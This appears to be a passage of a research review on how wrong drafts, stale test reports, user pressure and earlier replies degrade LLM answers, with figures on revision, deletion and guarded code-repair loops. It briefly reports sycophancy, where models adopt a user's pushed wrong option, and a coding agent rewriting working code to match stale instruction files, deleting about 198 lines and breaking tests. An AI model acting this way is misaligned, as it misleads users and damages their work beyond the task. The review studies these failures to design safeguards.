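Both methods use at least twice as much compute. The model with no draft was called only once, so the 92.0% for Nemotron 32B doesn't show that filtering a wrong draft is better than using the same compute for fresh attempts.

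A filter can also let the error through if it hides a wrong attempt but not the notes about it. In a test of 30 questions in *MoE-Context* (2026), a model that could see an earlier wrong attempt copied the attempt's wrong value 26 times and answered correctly 3 times. When the software hid the attempt but kept the model's note about it, the model copied the value 5 times and answered correctly 16 times. In all five cases, the note repeated the wrong value. When the software hid the note too, the model never copied the value and answered correctly 15 times.

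### Training a model to start over

Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples they had built to teach it to abandon a draft and start over only when it found an error. Half the examples had correct drafts and half had wrong ones. For a wrong draft, the example joined a check that found the error to reasoning from a separate attempt, in which the model had solved the problem without a draft. For a correct draft, the example ended by reusing the draft's answer.

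With a wrong draft in the context, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three maths sets. Training with a reward for correct final answers on the same problems raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

The training made the model much worse at solving problems when the draft was correct. Its scores on the four sets fell from 70.3–76.8% to 44.9–50.6%, which is roughly what the original model achieved with no draft, so the training removed most of the benefit of a correct draft. The paper suggests that the trained model may discard useful work too readily or put too much of its effort into checking.

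*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports two other ways that training with drafts can go wrong. A maths model learned to copy the answer when it was trained with correct drafts of the same problem, and to make small edits when those drafts were wrong. Wrong drafts of unrelated problems led to the longest and most varied reasoning, perhaps because the model had nothing to copy or edit.

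### When a draft is worth reading

The main test uses only wrong drafts and measures the harm they do. In ordinary revision, some drafts are right and can help, so the average effect depends on how often drafts are right.

Let *a*0 be a model's accuracy with no draft, *a*F its accuracy with a wrong draft and *a*T its accuracy with a correct one. If a share *q* of the drafts is correct, then:

accuracy with a draft = *q* × *a*T + (1 − *q*) × *a*F

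Reading the draft breaks even when this equals *a*0. Moving *a*F to the other side gives *q* × (*a*T − *a*F) = *a*0 − *a*F, so:

break-even *q* = (*a*0 − *a*F) / (*a*T − *a*F)

The appendix of *Contextual Drag* gives *a*T for GPT-OSS-20B on the four maths sets, which is enough to calculate the break-even share:

| Problems | No draft (*a*0) | Wrong draft (*a*F) | Correct draft (*a*T) | Break-even share of correct drafts |
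|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 62% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 73.6% | 61% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 70.3% | 47% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 76.8% | 68% |

If GPT-OSS-20B wrote its own drafts, the share of correct ones would be its accuracy with no draft. On every set, that is 7 to 10 points below break-even, and the formula predicts that one round of revision would lower accuracy by 4 to 6 points. The break-even condition is the same as Reitich's rule for when revision helps, where *a*F is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and 1 − *a*T is the share of right answers that it breaks.

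The prediction is rough because the drafts in the experiment came from stronger models, and the model's own drafts might affect it differently. The formula also treats right and wrong drafts as evenly spread across the problems, but drafts are more often right on easy problems than on hard ones.

Suppose a set contains equal numbers of easy and hard problems. On the easy ones, accuracy is 90% with no draft, 92% with a correct draft and 50% with a wrong one. On the hard ones, it is 10%, 60% and 5%. The model writes its own drafts, so half of them are correct overall. The pooled accuracies are 50%, 76% and 27.5%, which means that reading drafts would break even if 46% of them were correct, so reading them appears to help. Calculated separately, however, accuracy falls from 90% to 87.8% on the easy problems and rises only from 10% to 10.5% on the hard ones. The result is a small overall loss,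 because most of the correct drafts are for problems that the model could already solve.

### Repeated revision against independent attempts

Cheng and colleagues also tested revision as people normally use it. GPT-OSS-20B first answered without a draft, and each answer, right or wrong, became the draft for the next round. Over 16 runs, average accuracy gradually declined. Majority voting, which takes several independent answers and picks the most common, improved steadily as the number of answers grew. The decline fits what the break-even formula predicts, although the researchers chose this model because contextual drag affects it so badly.

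Revision and voting can use very different amounts of text, so a fair comparison has to give them the same amount. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared them this way for three small Qwen2.5 models on two sets of maths problems. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion, in which the model reflects on its answer and tries again, scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below majority voting. None of the seven methods in the study reliably beat voting. The models tested are much weaker than current ones and don't reason at length before answering.

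Newer models lose less accuracy on a second pass. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the MalAlgoQA question set fell from 96.78% to 96.36%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.21% to 83.14%.

Other experiments favour revision. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) compared repeated revision with one long stretch of reasoning in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AIME 2024, revision was more accurate for the same number of tokens. In each round, the model saw only the latest solution, without the reasoning behind it. Because the comparison was with a single long attempt, it doesn't show that revision beats voting. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) does report that revision beats voting with equal compute, for models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 families. But its method also takes a weighted vote over the successive answers, so a bad late revision doesn't automatically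 replace a good early answer.

The break-even formula helps explain why the results differ between models. GPT-5 lost nothing from one wrong draft on HMMT 2024, so even a small share of helpful correct drafts would make revision worthwhile. GPT-OSS-20B lost so much from wrong drafts that, on its best set, nearly half of all drafts had to be correct for revision to break even.

### Why reasoning protected the running sum

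These results seem to conflict with those of Sinha and colleagues, who found that reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models on the running sum. Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with thinking on, but wrong drafts lowered the models' accuracy on most tasks. The different tasks therefore probably explain the different results.

Neither reinforcement learning nor the removal of old reasoning, the two reasons Sinha and colleagues proposed, is enough by itself to protect a model in general. The Qwen3 models in both studies had been trained with reinforcement learning, and Cheng and colleagues had also removed the reasoning from their drafts.

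A more likely explanation is that the models could ignore the old answers in the running-sum experiment but not in the draft experiment. They could recalculate the sum from the user's messages, but the draft prompt told them to inspect a complete solution to the problem. A wrong total is also just one number, whereas a wrong solution contains a whole approach, often with many correct steps that make the conclusion look plausible.

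The instruction to check the draft can't be the only cause of the lower scores. On GPQA, Qwen3 32B scored 57.6% with no draft, 34.2% with a wrong draft it was told to check, and 22.7% with a wrong draft and no instruction to check it. But even without that instruction, the prompt presented the draft as something to fix or adopt. Neither study tested the explanation directly by giving a model the same wrong solution both as work to inspect and as old text it could ignore.

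Extra text may also make models reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote shorter reasoning when the context contained additional material, and that asking them to reason more thoroughly didn't make up for it. This could add to the harm from a wrong draft, but it can't account for most of that harm in GPT-OSS-20B, because correct drafts also add text and they raised that model's accuracy by 18 to 30 points.

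## Telling a model to disregard an error, or deleting it

Cheng and colleagues found that warning a model about a wrong draft helped some models but not others. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared removing text with telling a model to disregard it, as people do when they write "forget what I said earlier" to a chatbot.

### A wrong answer that the user takes back

Each test item is a multiple-choice question with one wrong option picked at random in advance. The user pushes that option three times, saying first that it might be the answer, then that they are pretty sure it is, and finally that it is definitely correct. The model answers after each message. The user then backs down and asks the model to answer from factual knowledge only.

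Shnaidman measured the probability that the model gave to each option's letter as its next word. The main result is a residual gap, which the paper calls sycophancy hysteresis:

residual gap = P(wrong option after the repair) − P(wrong option in a clean conversation)

The subtraction is necessary because some wrong options are tempting even when nobody pushes them.

On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral 7B gave the wrong option an average probability of 0.091 in a clean conversation. This rose to 0.915 after the user's third push toward that option, and fell only to 0.750 after the user told the model to ignore the earlier preference. The instruction undid only about a fifth of the rise, leaving a residual gap of 0.659 from the clean conversation. Of the 163 questions out of 500 that the model answered correctly in a clean conversation, it got 131 wrong after the pressure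 and the reset.

The same instruction worked much better for Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Pressure raised the probability of the wrong option from 0.096 to 0.926, and the instruction brought it back down to 0.107, which is 0.011 above where it started.

Conversation length doesn't explain the gaps. When Shnaidman replaced the pressure with neutral reminders to be factual, the average gap was −0.007, compared with 0.303 with pressure. Even a single earlier message saying the option was incorrect left a gap of 0.072.

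### Instructions compared with deletion

Shnaidman tried eight repairs on seven models and two sets of questions, which makes 14 pairs of model and question set. A repair passed for a pair only if the gap was within 0.025 of zero, accuracy was no more than one percentage point below the clean level, and three other measures of the answer probabilities were close to their clean levels.

| Repair | What the model reads | Pairs restored |
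|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | Full history, then a request to ignore the earlier preference | 2 of 14 |
| Retraction | Full history, then the user's admission of having been wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System instruction | Full history, with a standing order to ignore unsupported claims | 2 of 14 |
| Self-check | Full history, then a request to verify the answer first | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A note that the user discussed some options and verified none | 11 of 14 |
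| Reconstructed task state | The question, the options and a note excluding earlier claims | 12 of 14 |
| Deletion | The question alone | 14 of 14 |
| Truncation | The question and the final request to ignore earlier preferences | 14 of 14 |

This standard is strict. After an ordinary reset on TruthfulQA, the gap for Qwen2.5 7B was only 0.011, but the model still failed because its accuracy was 66.6% instead of 70.0%. The low counts therefore mean that instructions rarely restored the clean behaviour completely, though they often reduced the harm.

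The design almost guarantees a perfect score for deletion. After deletion, the model reads the same question and instruction, word for word, as in the clean conversation, and the scoring involves no random sampling. Truncation adds only a request to ignore something the model can no longer see. The summary and the reconstructed task state are also fixed texts, and neither singles out the wrong option. Their few failures probably came from the new wording, which could shift the probabilities enough to miss such narrow limits.

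The partial removals are more informative because their outcome was open. For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the user's pushes a few at a time:

| Pressure left in the history | Average residual gap |
|---|---|
| All three pushes | 0.462 |
| The weak and medium pushes | 0.408 |
| The weak push only | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

One tentative suggestion left a gap 60% as large as all three pushes did, even though the user later withdrew it. Deleting only the most obviously misleading message from a transcript may therefore leave most of the harm in place. These five pairs already had large gaps, so the effect on a typical model is probably smaller.

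All seven models are small and open-weight, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and are much weaker than the models of late 2026. The error also comes from a user, whereas in revision it is usually in the model's own draft. The full history includes the model's own answers, many of which had come to agree with the user, but the experiment can't separate their influence from that of the user's claims.

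### Adding evidence instead of deleting

In another condition, Shnaidman kept the whole false history and added a block of trusted evidence. Accuracy averaged 0.929 over the 14 pairs, compared with 0.368 after an ordinary reset. The models chose the user's wrong option on 4.3% of questions instead of 41.2%.

The evidence came from the benchmarks' reference answers, so it nearly gave the models the solution. On MMLU-Pro, the models averaged about 22% after a reset, 37% after deletion and 90% with the evidence. Deletion only returned them to their unaided performance, which was low on these questions.

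This makes 0.929 an upper limit on how much evidence can help. In practice, evidence is usually less complete. The failing test for `stats.py`, for instance, gave the expected value of 6 but didn't identify the faulty line. Still, the result shows that a model can answer correctly with a false history in its context if reliable evidence contradicts that history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues found the same with newer models, which did better when a note identified the mistake and gave the right value.

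### When the user corrects an interpretation

A model can also misunderstand a request and be corrected only after it has written an answer. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model assumes the review is a board meeting and writes strategic prose. When the user explains that it is an engineering postmortem, the model adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a board presentation.

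The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks in which a later message clarified an ambiguous first request. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer, including its own, on how much of the superseded interpretation remained.

The order of the messages affected success rates even when the information was equivalent. Pro succeeded on 50.0% of the tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference may be ordinary sensitivity to where information appears in a prompt.

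When the ambiguous request came first, coding had the most residue, with an average score of 0.256 compared with 0.125 for writing. Coding also had the lowest success rate, 24.4% compared with 69.3% for writing. A model can change a memo's tone sentence by sentence, but a wrong assumption about an interface affects every function that uses it. In a related test, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of coding cases and changed their behaviour in 86.4%.

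In one small experiment, an instruction did remove the residue. The researchers left the history in place but, after the clarification, told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The residue score fell from 0.100 to zero and success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, though most answers still failed. This result is tentative because all the paper's follow-up experiments together had only 200 trials.

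Lin and colleagues' result seems to contradict Shnaidman's, but the studies differ in several ways. Lin and colleagues' judge looked for visible traces in finished answers, while Shnaidman's measure detects small shifts in probability. The Gemini models are also much more capable. Perhaps most importantly, a clarification gives the model information about what the user wants, so it works partly as evidence. The retraction in Shnaidman's test only marked an earlier claim as wrong.

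Lin and colleagues also tried to prevent the error. When the model answered directly, it committed to a wrong interpretation in 40.0% of cases and had an average residue score of 1.20. Both figures fell to zero when it resolved the ambiguity before answering. This was another small test, but it suggests that asking a question at the start can avoid the need for a later repair.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

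A more drastic option is to delete everything the model has written and keep the user's messages. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, using Qwen3 4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. (The lead author is not the Huang who led the 2023 study of self-correction.) GPT-5 compared each reply with one written from the full history, judging its quality and whether it stayed on topic.

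| What the model read, besides the new message | Comparable quality | Comparably on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| The latest exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard here, since it includes cases where results with the shorter history were slightly but measurably worse. The earlier replies in this test also came from the chatbots in the original conversations. When the earlier replies were the models' own, GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model did better without them.

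Removing the model's earlier replies worked best when the user had moved on to a new request. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that made sense on their own, and the model handled these about equally well with and without its earlier replies. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java. A model can often follow such feedback by starting again from the original request.

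The remaining 33.1% referred to something earlier without giving specific feedback. In one conversation, the user asked for references, then wrote that "the second one" was not working. Without the list, the model can't identify which reference the user means. Across both kinds of follow-up, the version without replies won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3 4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

Revision often belongs to this last group, because the draft may exist only in the model's latest reply.

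Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to determine at each turn whether to include GPT-5.2's earlier replies in its context. This kept more than 99% of the performance achieved with the full history while using 87% of the tokens, a modest reduction. The classifier was only a weak predictor of when the earlier replies would help.

### Errors that earlier replies carry forward

The same study used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for cases in which GPT-5.2's earlier replies had damaged later ones. Haiku flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. The researchers checked only some of these by hand.

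They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed, and a second attempt might have avoided some of the errors anyway. The result does make length an unlikely cause, as Shnaidman's control did.

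In a test with answers that could be checked directly, researchers gave the models 103 grade-school maths problems one piece at a time. Accuracy partly recovered when they removed the models' earlier replies. In one problem, the models had to work out how much tea there was at the start of a party. Ten quarts remained after four students had drunk 1.5 quarts each and 16 had drunk 2 quarts each, so the correct total was 10 + 6 + 32 = 48 quarts, or 12 gallons. GPT-5.2 had already given an answer when it knew only about the first four students. When it was told about the other 16, it counted them instead of the first four and answered 10.5 gallons. With its earlier replies removed, it added up the amounts in all the user's messages and got 12 gallons.

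A coding example shows a different kind of carryover. GPT-5.2 invented the locations of some files in a charting library, and the user sent a correction with the proper function names. The model agreed and changed the function names but kept the invented locations. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote the correct locations. As in the running sum, the user's messages contained everything the model needed.

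One-sentence summaries avoided some of this carryover because they left out the old code. In one conversation, the first reply contained a long program, and the user later asked for an unrelated function. The model reused the program when given the full reply, but wrote the requested function when given only a summary.

In experiments by Lin and colleagues, summaries raised success from 43.2% to 48.7% but also raised the residue score from 0.177 to 0.228. In a separate analysis, 62.5% of the summaries presented an open question as settled. A short summary can leave out a faulty line of code, but it may state a misunderstanding of the task as fact. Shnaidman's neutral summary avoided this problem because its fixed wording described every claim as unverified. A model that writes its own summary may be unable to identify which claims need that warning.

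### Repairing a single faulty turn

If only one turn is wrong, the ideal repair removes that turn and keeps the rest. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces Loci, a method for finding the wrong turn. Most of its tests use the game of 20 Questions, in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden target. Each recorded answer rules out some candidates. If the assistant misrecords an answer, it may rule out the target and eventually make a wrong guess. When the user rejects that guess, the assistant can tell that there was an error, but not which turn contains it.

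For each remaining candidate, Loci computes which recorded answers would have to be wrong if that candidate were the target. It gives more weight to candidates that require fewer errors. A recorded answer's score is the total probability of the candidates it rules out.

Suppose the assistant has recorded that the target can fly, is a bird and is larger than a cat. It guesses a swan, and the user rejects the guess. The other candidates are an ostrich, an emu, a bat and a horse. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, every additional error makes a candidate nine times less likely:

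| Candidate | Answers that would be wrong | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | Can fly | 9 |
| Emu | Can fly | 9 |
| Bat | Is a bird; larger than a cat | 1 |
| Horse | Can fly; is a bird | 1 |

The weights add up to 20. "Can fly" rules out the ostrich, the emu and the horse, so its score is 19/20, or 0.95. "Is a bird" scores 0.10 and "larger than a cat" scores 0.05. Loci would therefore mark the first answer as suspect.

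It can then delete the suspect answer, spend a turn asking the user to confirm it, or carry on. The adaptive version deletes an answer when the score is high, checks it when the score is middling and otherwise continues. Morosini and colleagues compared these repairs with starting over, which kept only the fact that the rejected guess was wrong. They counted the extra questions, checks and wrong guesses that the assistant needed to recover:

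| Repair | 20 Questions, planted errors | 20 Questions, natural errors | Hotel and restaurant requests, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start over | 63.8 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Check answers in random order | 14.8 | 21.9 | 3.5 |
| Loci, check each suspect | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| Loci, delete each suspect | 30.2 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| Loci, adaptive | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

Starting over took by far the most extra interactions of any repair in 20 Questions. It discarded all the correct answers, and the assistant could make new mistakes while collecting them again. With planted errors in 10% of the answers, a restart took 16.4 extra interactions. With errors in 50%, it took 122.0, compared with 14.8 for the adaptive repair.

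Restarts did much better on the hotel and restaurant requests, where they took less work than checking answers in random order. These conversations contained only two or three relevant turns on average, and the assistant recorded every new answer correctly after the failure. Lost information was so easy to recover that deleting suspect answers without checking them worked best.

Llama 3.1 8B was poor at locating its own errors. The researchers asked it to rank its recorded answers from the natural-error games it had played by how likely they were to need repair. Recovery using this ranking took 21.2 interactions on average, about as many as checking in random order, while Loci needed 12.5 in the same comparison. A stronger model might do better, but the test used only this one.

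Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, a user whose aim doesn't change, and truthful replies when it checks a recorded answer that may be wrong. A request for a program rarely comes with such a list, and one wrong assumption may affect dozens of lines of code instead of a single recorded answer.

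## Code repair loops that lose correct answers

Coding agents often revise a program in a repair loop, using test results as feedback. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when the loop continues after the model has written a correct program.

One experiment used 30 faulty Python functions based on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. In each run, Qwen2.5 7B revised one function three times, and the evidence it received before every revision followed one of six conditions. The most detailed was a current trace, which reported how many tests the latest program had passed and described up to three failures. In the other conditions, the model received only a pass-or-fail verdict, a reversed verdict, a verdict on an earlier version, a trace of an earlier version, or nothing. Five repetitions of each combination gave 900 runs, 150 for each condition.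 A program counted as correct only if it also passed two sets of tests that the model never saw.

### How accuracy fell while more runs succeeded

These are the results for the 150 runs with current traces:

| After revision | Correct now | Correct at some point so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% (123 runs) | 82.0% (123 runs) |
| 2 | 67.3% (101) | 84.7% (127) |
| 3 | 69.3% (104) | 85.3% (128) |

The last column can't fall, because it includes every run that has produced a correct program at any point. The middle column falls whenever the model breaks more programs than it fixes.

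Every run started with a faulty program, so the table shows exactly what happened in the second revision. Four runs became correct for the first time, so the model fixed 4 of the 27 programs that were still wrong. But the number of correct programs fell by 22, so the model must have broken 26 of the 123 correct ones. By the end, 24 runs had produced a correct program and lost it.

Accuracy did not fall with less detailed evidence. With a current pass-or-fail verdict, it stayed at 70.0% and then rose to 72.0%. With no evidence, it stayed at 68.7% and then rose to 70.7%. With traces from an earlier version, it rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, then fell to 66.0%. Current traces produced by far the best first revision, but that lead disappeared after the next revision.

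Most real loops would have stopped earlier because they end when the tests pass. Gao and colleagues later applied stopping rules to the 900 recorded runs. If the loop stopped as soon as the model declared itself finished, 70.3% of runs ended with an accepted, correct program. Requiring the program to pass the visible tests as well raised this to 77.8% and cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 29.5% to 2.4%.

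### When another round does harm

Let *q* be the share of programs that are correct now, *α* the share of wrong programs that one round fixes, and *β* the share of correct programs that it breaks. The round fixes (1 − *q*)*α* of all programs and breaks *qβ* of them, so:

change per round = (1 − *q*)*α* − *qβ*

In the second revision with current traces, *q* was 0.82, *α* was 4/27 and *β* was 26/123. The formula gives 0.027 − 0.173, a loss of 14.7 percentage points, which matches the table.

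The change is zero when (1 − *q*)*α* = *qβ*. Adding *qα* to both sides gives *α* = *q*(*α* + *β*), so the break-even point is:

threshold = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Another round of revision lowers the number of correct programs on average if the share already correct is above a threshold. In the second revision, the threshold was 41%, half the share that was correct at the time. This threshold is Reitich's rule for when revision helps, solved for the starting accuracy instead of the repair rate.

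If *α* and *β* stay constant, accuracy also settles at the threshold after many rounds. Accuracy after a round is *α* + (1 − *α* − *β*)*q*, so each round multiplies the distance from the threshold by (1 − *α* − *β*). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derived the same convergence for single questions. Repeated revision therefore lowers the accuracy of a set of programs that starts above the threshold, even if the model is good at repairs.

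The threshold varies too much for any fixed number of rounds to be safe. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured thresholds between 28.9% and 95.4% for small models, with the lowest under deliberately unsuitable prompts. On grade-school maths, five forced rounds raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5% in a favourable setting and cut it from 70.0% to 11.6% in a bad one. In the bad setting, a rule that estimated *α* and *β* and stopped when another round looked harmful ended at 72.2% accuracy, not significantly different from making no revisions.

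Larger models can also lose accuracy this way. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng found that o3-mini gained 3.4 points from correcting itself and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while GPT-5 got worse. The models that avoided losses changed fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers to incorrect ones.

### The same program with different evidence

Comparing regression rates across the 900 runs would be misleading because the evidence also affects which programs become correct in the first place. Gao and colleagues therefore held the starting programs constant, using one wrong and one correct program for each of 27 tasks. They gave a model the same program with different evidence, asked for one revision, and allowed it to return the code unchanged. They repeated each combination of program type and evidence five times per task, for a total of 135 attempts per combination. They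 ran the test with Qwen2.5 7B and then with the 14B version.

One kind of evidence was neutral filler, which had as many characters as a test report but no information about the task. Another was a stale trace, a failure report on the wrong program presented as if it described the correct one.

| Evidence | Wrong programs fixed, 7B | Wrong programs fixed, 14B | Correct programs broken, 7B | Correct programs broken, 14B |
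|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current verdict | 105 | 115 | 0 | 4 |
| Current trace | 113 | 120 | 5 | 4 |
| No evidence | 97 | 126 | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral filler | 105 | 119 | 2 | 17 |
| Stale trace | not tested | not tested | 12 | 34 |

If 90% of a set of programs is already correct and the 14B model revises all of them once, the change in accuracy with current traces is 0.1 × 120/135 − 0.9 × 4/135, a gain of about 6 points. With neutral filler, it is 0.1 × 119/135 − 0.9 × 17/135, a loss of about 2.5 points. The model repairs incorrect programs at almost the same rate in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the correct programs it breaks. Revision lowers accuracy when the share of programs already correct is above 96.8% with current traces or 87.5% with filler.

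This is only an illustration, because pooled rates ignore differences in difficulty, as in the earlier example of easy and hard problems. In the 900 runs, with current traces, the 7B model fixed 82% of wrong programs in the first round but only 15% of those still wrong in the second. At a 15% repair rate, the 6-point gain would become a loss of about 1 point.

Reitich tested how well pooled rates predict accuracy after revision, using arithmetic problems with five levels of nesting. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 points when the mix of levels stayed the same, and by 7.1 points when the test contained only one level. Using separate rates for each level roughly halved the larger error.

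### Old reports that restore fixed bugs

Stale traces led the 14B model to break 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 for current traces, a difference of 22.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0). Of the study's 12 planned comparisons in this test, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The 7B model's results were in the same direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

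One task is to write a Caesar cipher, which encrypts text by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The correct shift is 4, but the faulty program used 12. For the input "hi", a report on the faulty program could therefore list "lm" as the expected output and "tu" as the actual output.

Gao and colleagues gave the 7B model the correct program along with an old report of this kind. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were still right, but the statement that the current program had failed was false. In all five repetitions, the model changed the shift from 4 back to 12. The study doesn't establish why the model returned to exactly 12, though the old outputs may have led to that value.

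The 14B model never made this mistake on the cipher, but stale traces made it break two other programs in every repetition. Its 34 regressions came from 12 of the 27 tasks. Whether a stale trace does damage therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

Some of the harm may come from giving the model any long text alongside a correct program. The 14B model broke 17 programs when given neutral filler, half as many as with stale traces, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. It edited the correct program in 77.8% of attempts with filler and 81.5% with stale traces, but in only 47.4% with current traces. Each edit risked introducing a bug, though most did no damage.

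Other unnecessary material can have a similar effect. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 when it saw only the task and its program, and 100 when it also saw material that another model had written to help it.

The stale-trace test was harsher than many real situations because the old report had the wrong label. In an ordinary transcript, an old report appears above the edit that made it obsolete, so a model can in principle recognise it as old. Gao and colleagues didn't measure how often reports are mislabelled in practice.

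Coding agents also read instruction files that can go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested projects whose instructions for agents no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the instructions, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote the code. Adding one sentence intended to make agents follow the code stopped Codex CLI from rewriting it.

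### Tying evidence to a version and keeping checkpoints

Gao and colleagues propose a set of safeguards that the software around the model can enforce. A round works like this:

1. The software runs the tests and stores the result with a hash of the code and a hash of the tests. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes.
2. Before using a report, it compares these hashes with the current files. If they differ, it cannot use the report to justify an edit and can run the tests again.
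3. It asks the model for one of three actions: keep the program, replace it with a patch, or escalate the problem to someone else.
4. It tests a patch separately. If the patch fails, the current program or the last checkpoint stays in place.
5. Before finishing, it runs the required checks again on the version that it is about to deliver.

In the cipher example, the first hash check would have caught the old report. The software could then have tested the version with a shift of 4, found that it passed, and kept it. Clearing the conversation during debugging also removes old reports, but a hash check removes only those that no longer describe the code.

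The explicit "keep" action also solves a more mundane problem. All five regressions that the 7B model made with current traces came from one task, in which it replied only "STATUS: DONE". The software accepted only code, so it treated the reply as an invalid patch and counted a correct program as broken. Treating the reply as "keep" would have preserved the program.

Giving a model the option to leave code alone doesn't ensure that it uses the option well. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents received reports of bugs that had already been fixed, and they made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Prompts that allowed them to do nothing reduced these edits but also led them to leave some broken code alone. Liu and Meng got a better result by telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first. The rate at which it broke correct answers fell from 2% to zero, which turned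 a 6.2-point loss into a 0.2-point gain.

Gao and colleagues checked the safeguards against the regressions they had recorded from frozen programs. Version checks would have blocked all 12 of the 7B model's regressions from stale traces and all 34 of the 14B model's. Combining version checks with the explicit actions would have cut total regressions from 19 to 2 for the 7B model and from 69 to 33 for the 14B model. Checkpoints that required programs to pass the second set of tests would have stopped all 19 of the 7B model's regressions but missed two of the 14B model's, because those faulty programs failed only the third set. This analysis shows which recorded edits the safeguards would have rejected, but not what the models would have done next.

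### How much a passing test proves

An agent's own tests often miss faults. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 on bugs from real projects. In 81% to 100% of the failed cases, the patch passed the tests the agent chose to run but failed the official ones. A checkpoint based on the agent's own tests would have saved most of the faulty patches as correct.

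When the two agents in that study could not run tests, they solved only 1.25 percentage points fewer bugs on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens. The agents often solved a bug with a single edit, so a repair loop could add little. These were well-known public bugs, and the result may not hold for longer work in which an early mistake affects later changes.

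A second model is an uncertain substitute for tests. Gao and colleagues had three models judge the revisions from the 900 runs and set each model's threshold so that it accepted 70% of them. Among the accepted programs, 5.0% were wrong when Qwen2.5 7B judged them in a fresh context and 4.1% when the 14B version did. With DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B as the judge, 24.0% were wrong, although it came from a different model family and might have been expected to make different mistakes. The two Qwen models judged better but tended to accept the same wrong programs, so requiring both to approve would add less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

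### What the safeguards cost

Gao and colleagues then used the safeguards in live loops with the 7B model. They started from the same 27 wrong and 27 correct programs, with five repetitions and up to three steps per run. The ordinary loop adopted every patch that the software could read. The guarded loop checked the version of each report, adopted a patch only if it passed the second set of tests, and kept the last good version.

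| Result | Ordinary loop | Guarded loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Runs that finished with an accepted, correct program | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

The drop from 13 regressions to none was not statistically significant, and all 13 came from three tasks. The guarded loop also repaired fewer wrong programs, possibly because some repairs need several edits and rejecting the first partial repair sends the model back to the original fault.

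The bottom row points to a different drawback. The first two rows add up to 228 correct final programs for the guarded loop and 222 for the ordinary loop. But the guarded loop accepted only 211 of its correct programs as finished, leaving 17 that it never declared complete, compared with three for the ordinary loop.

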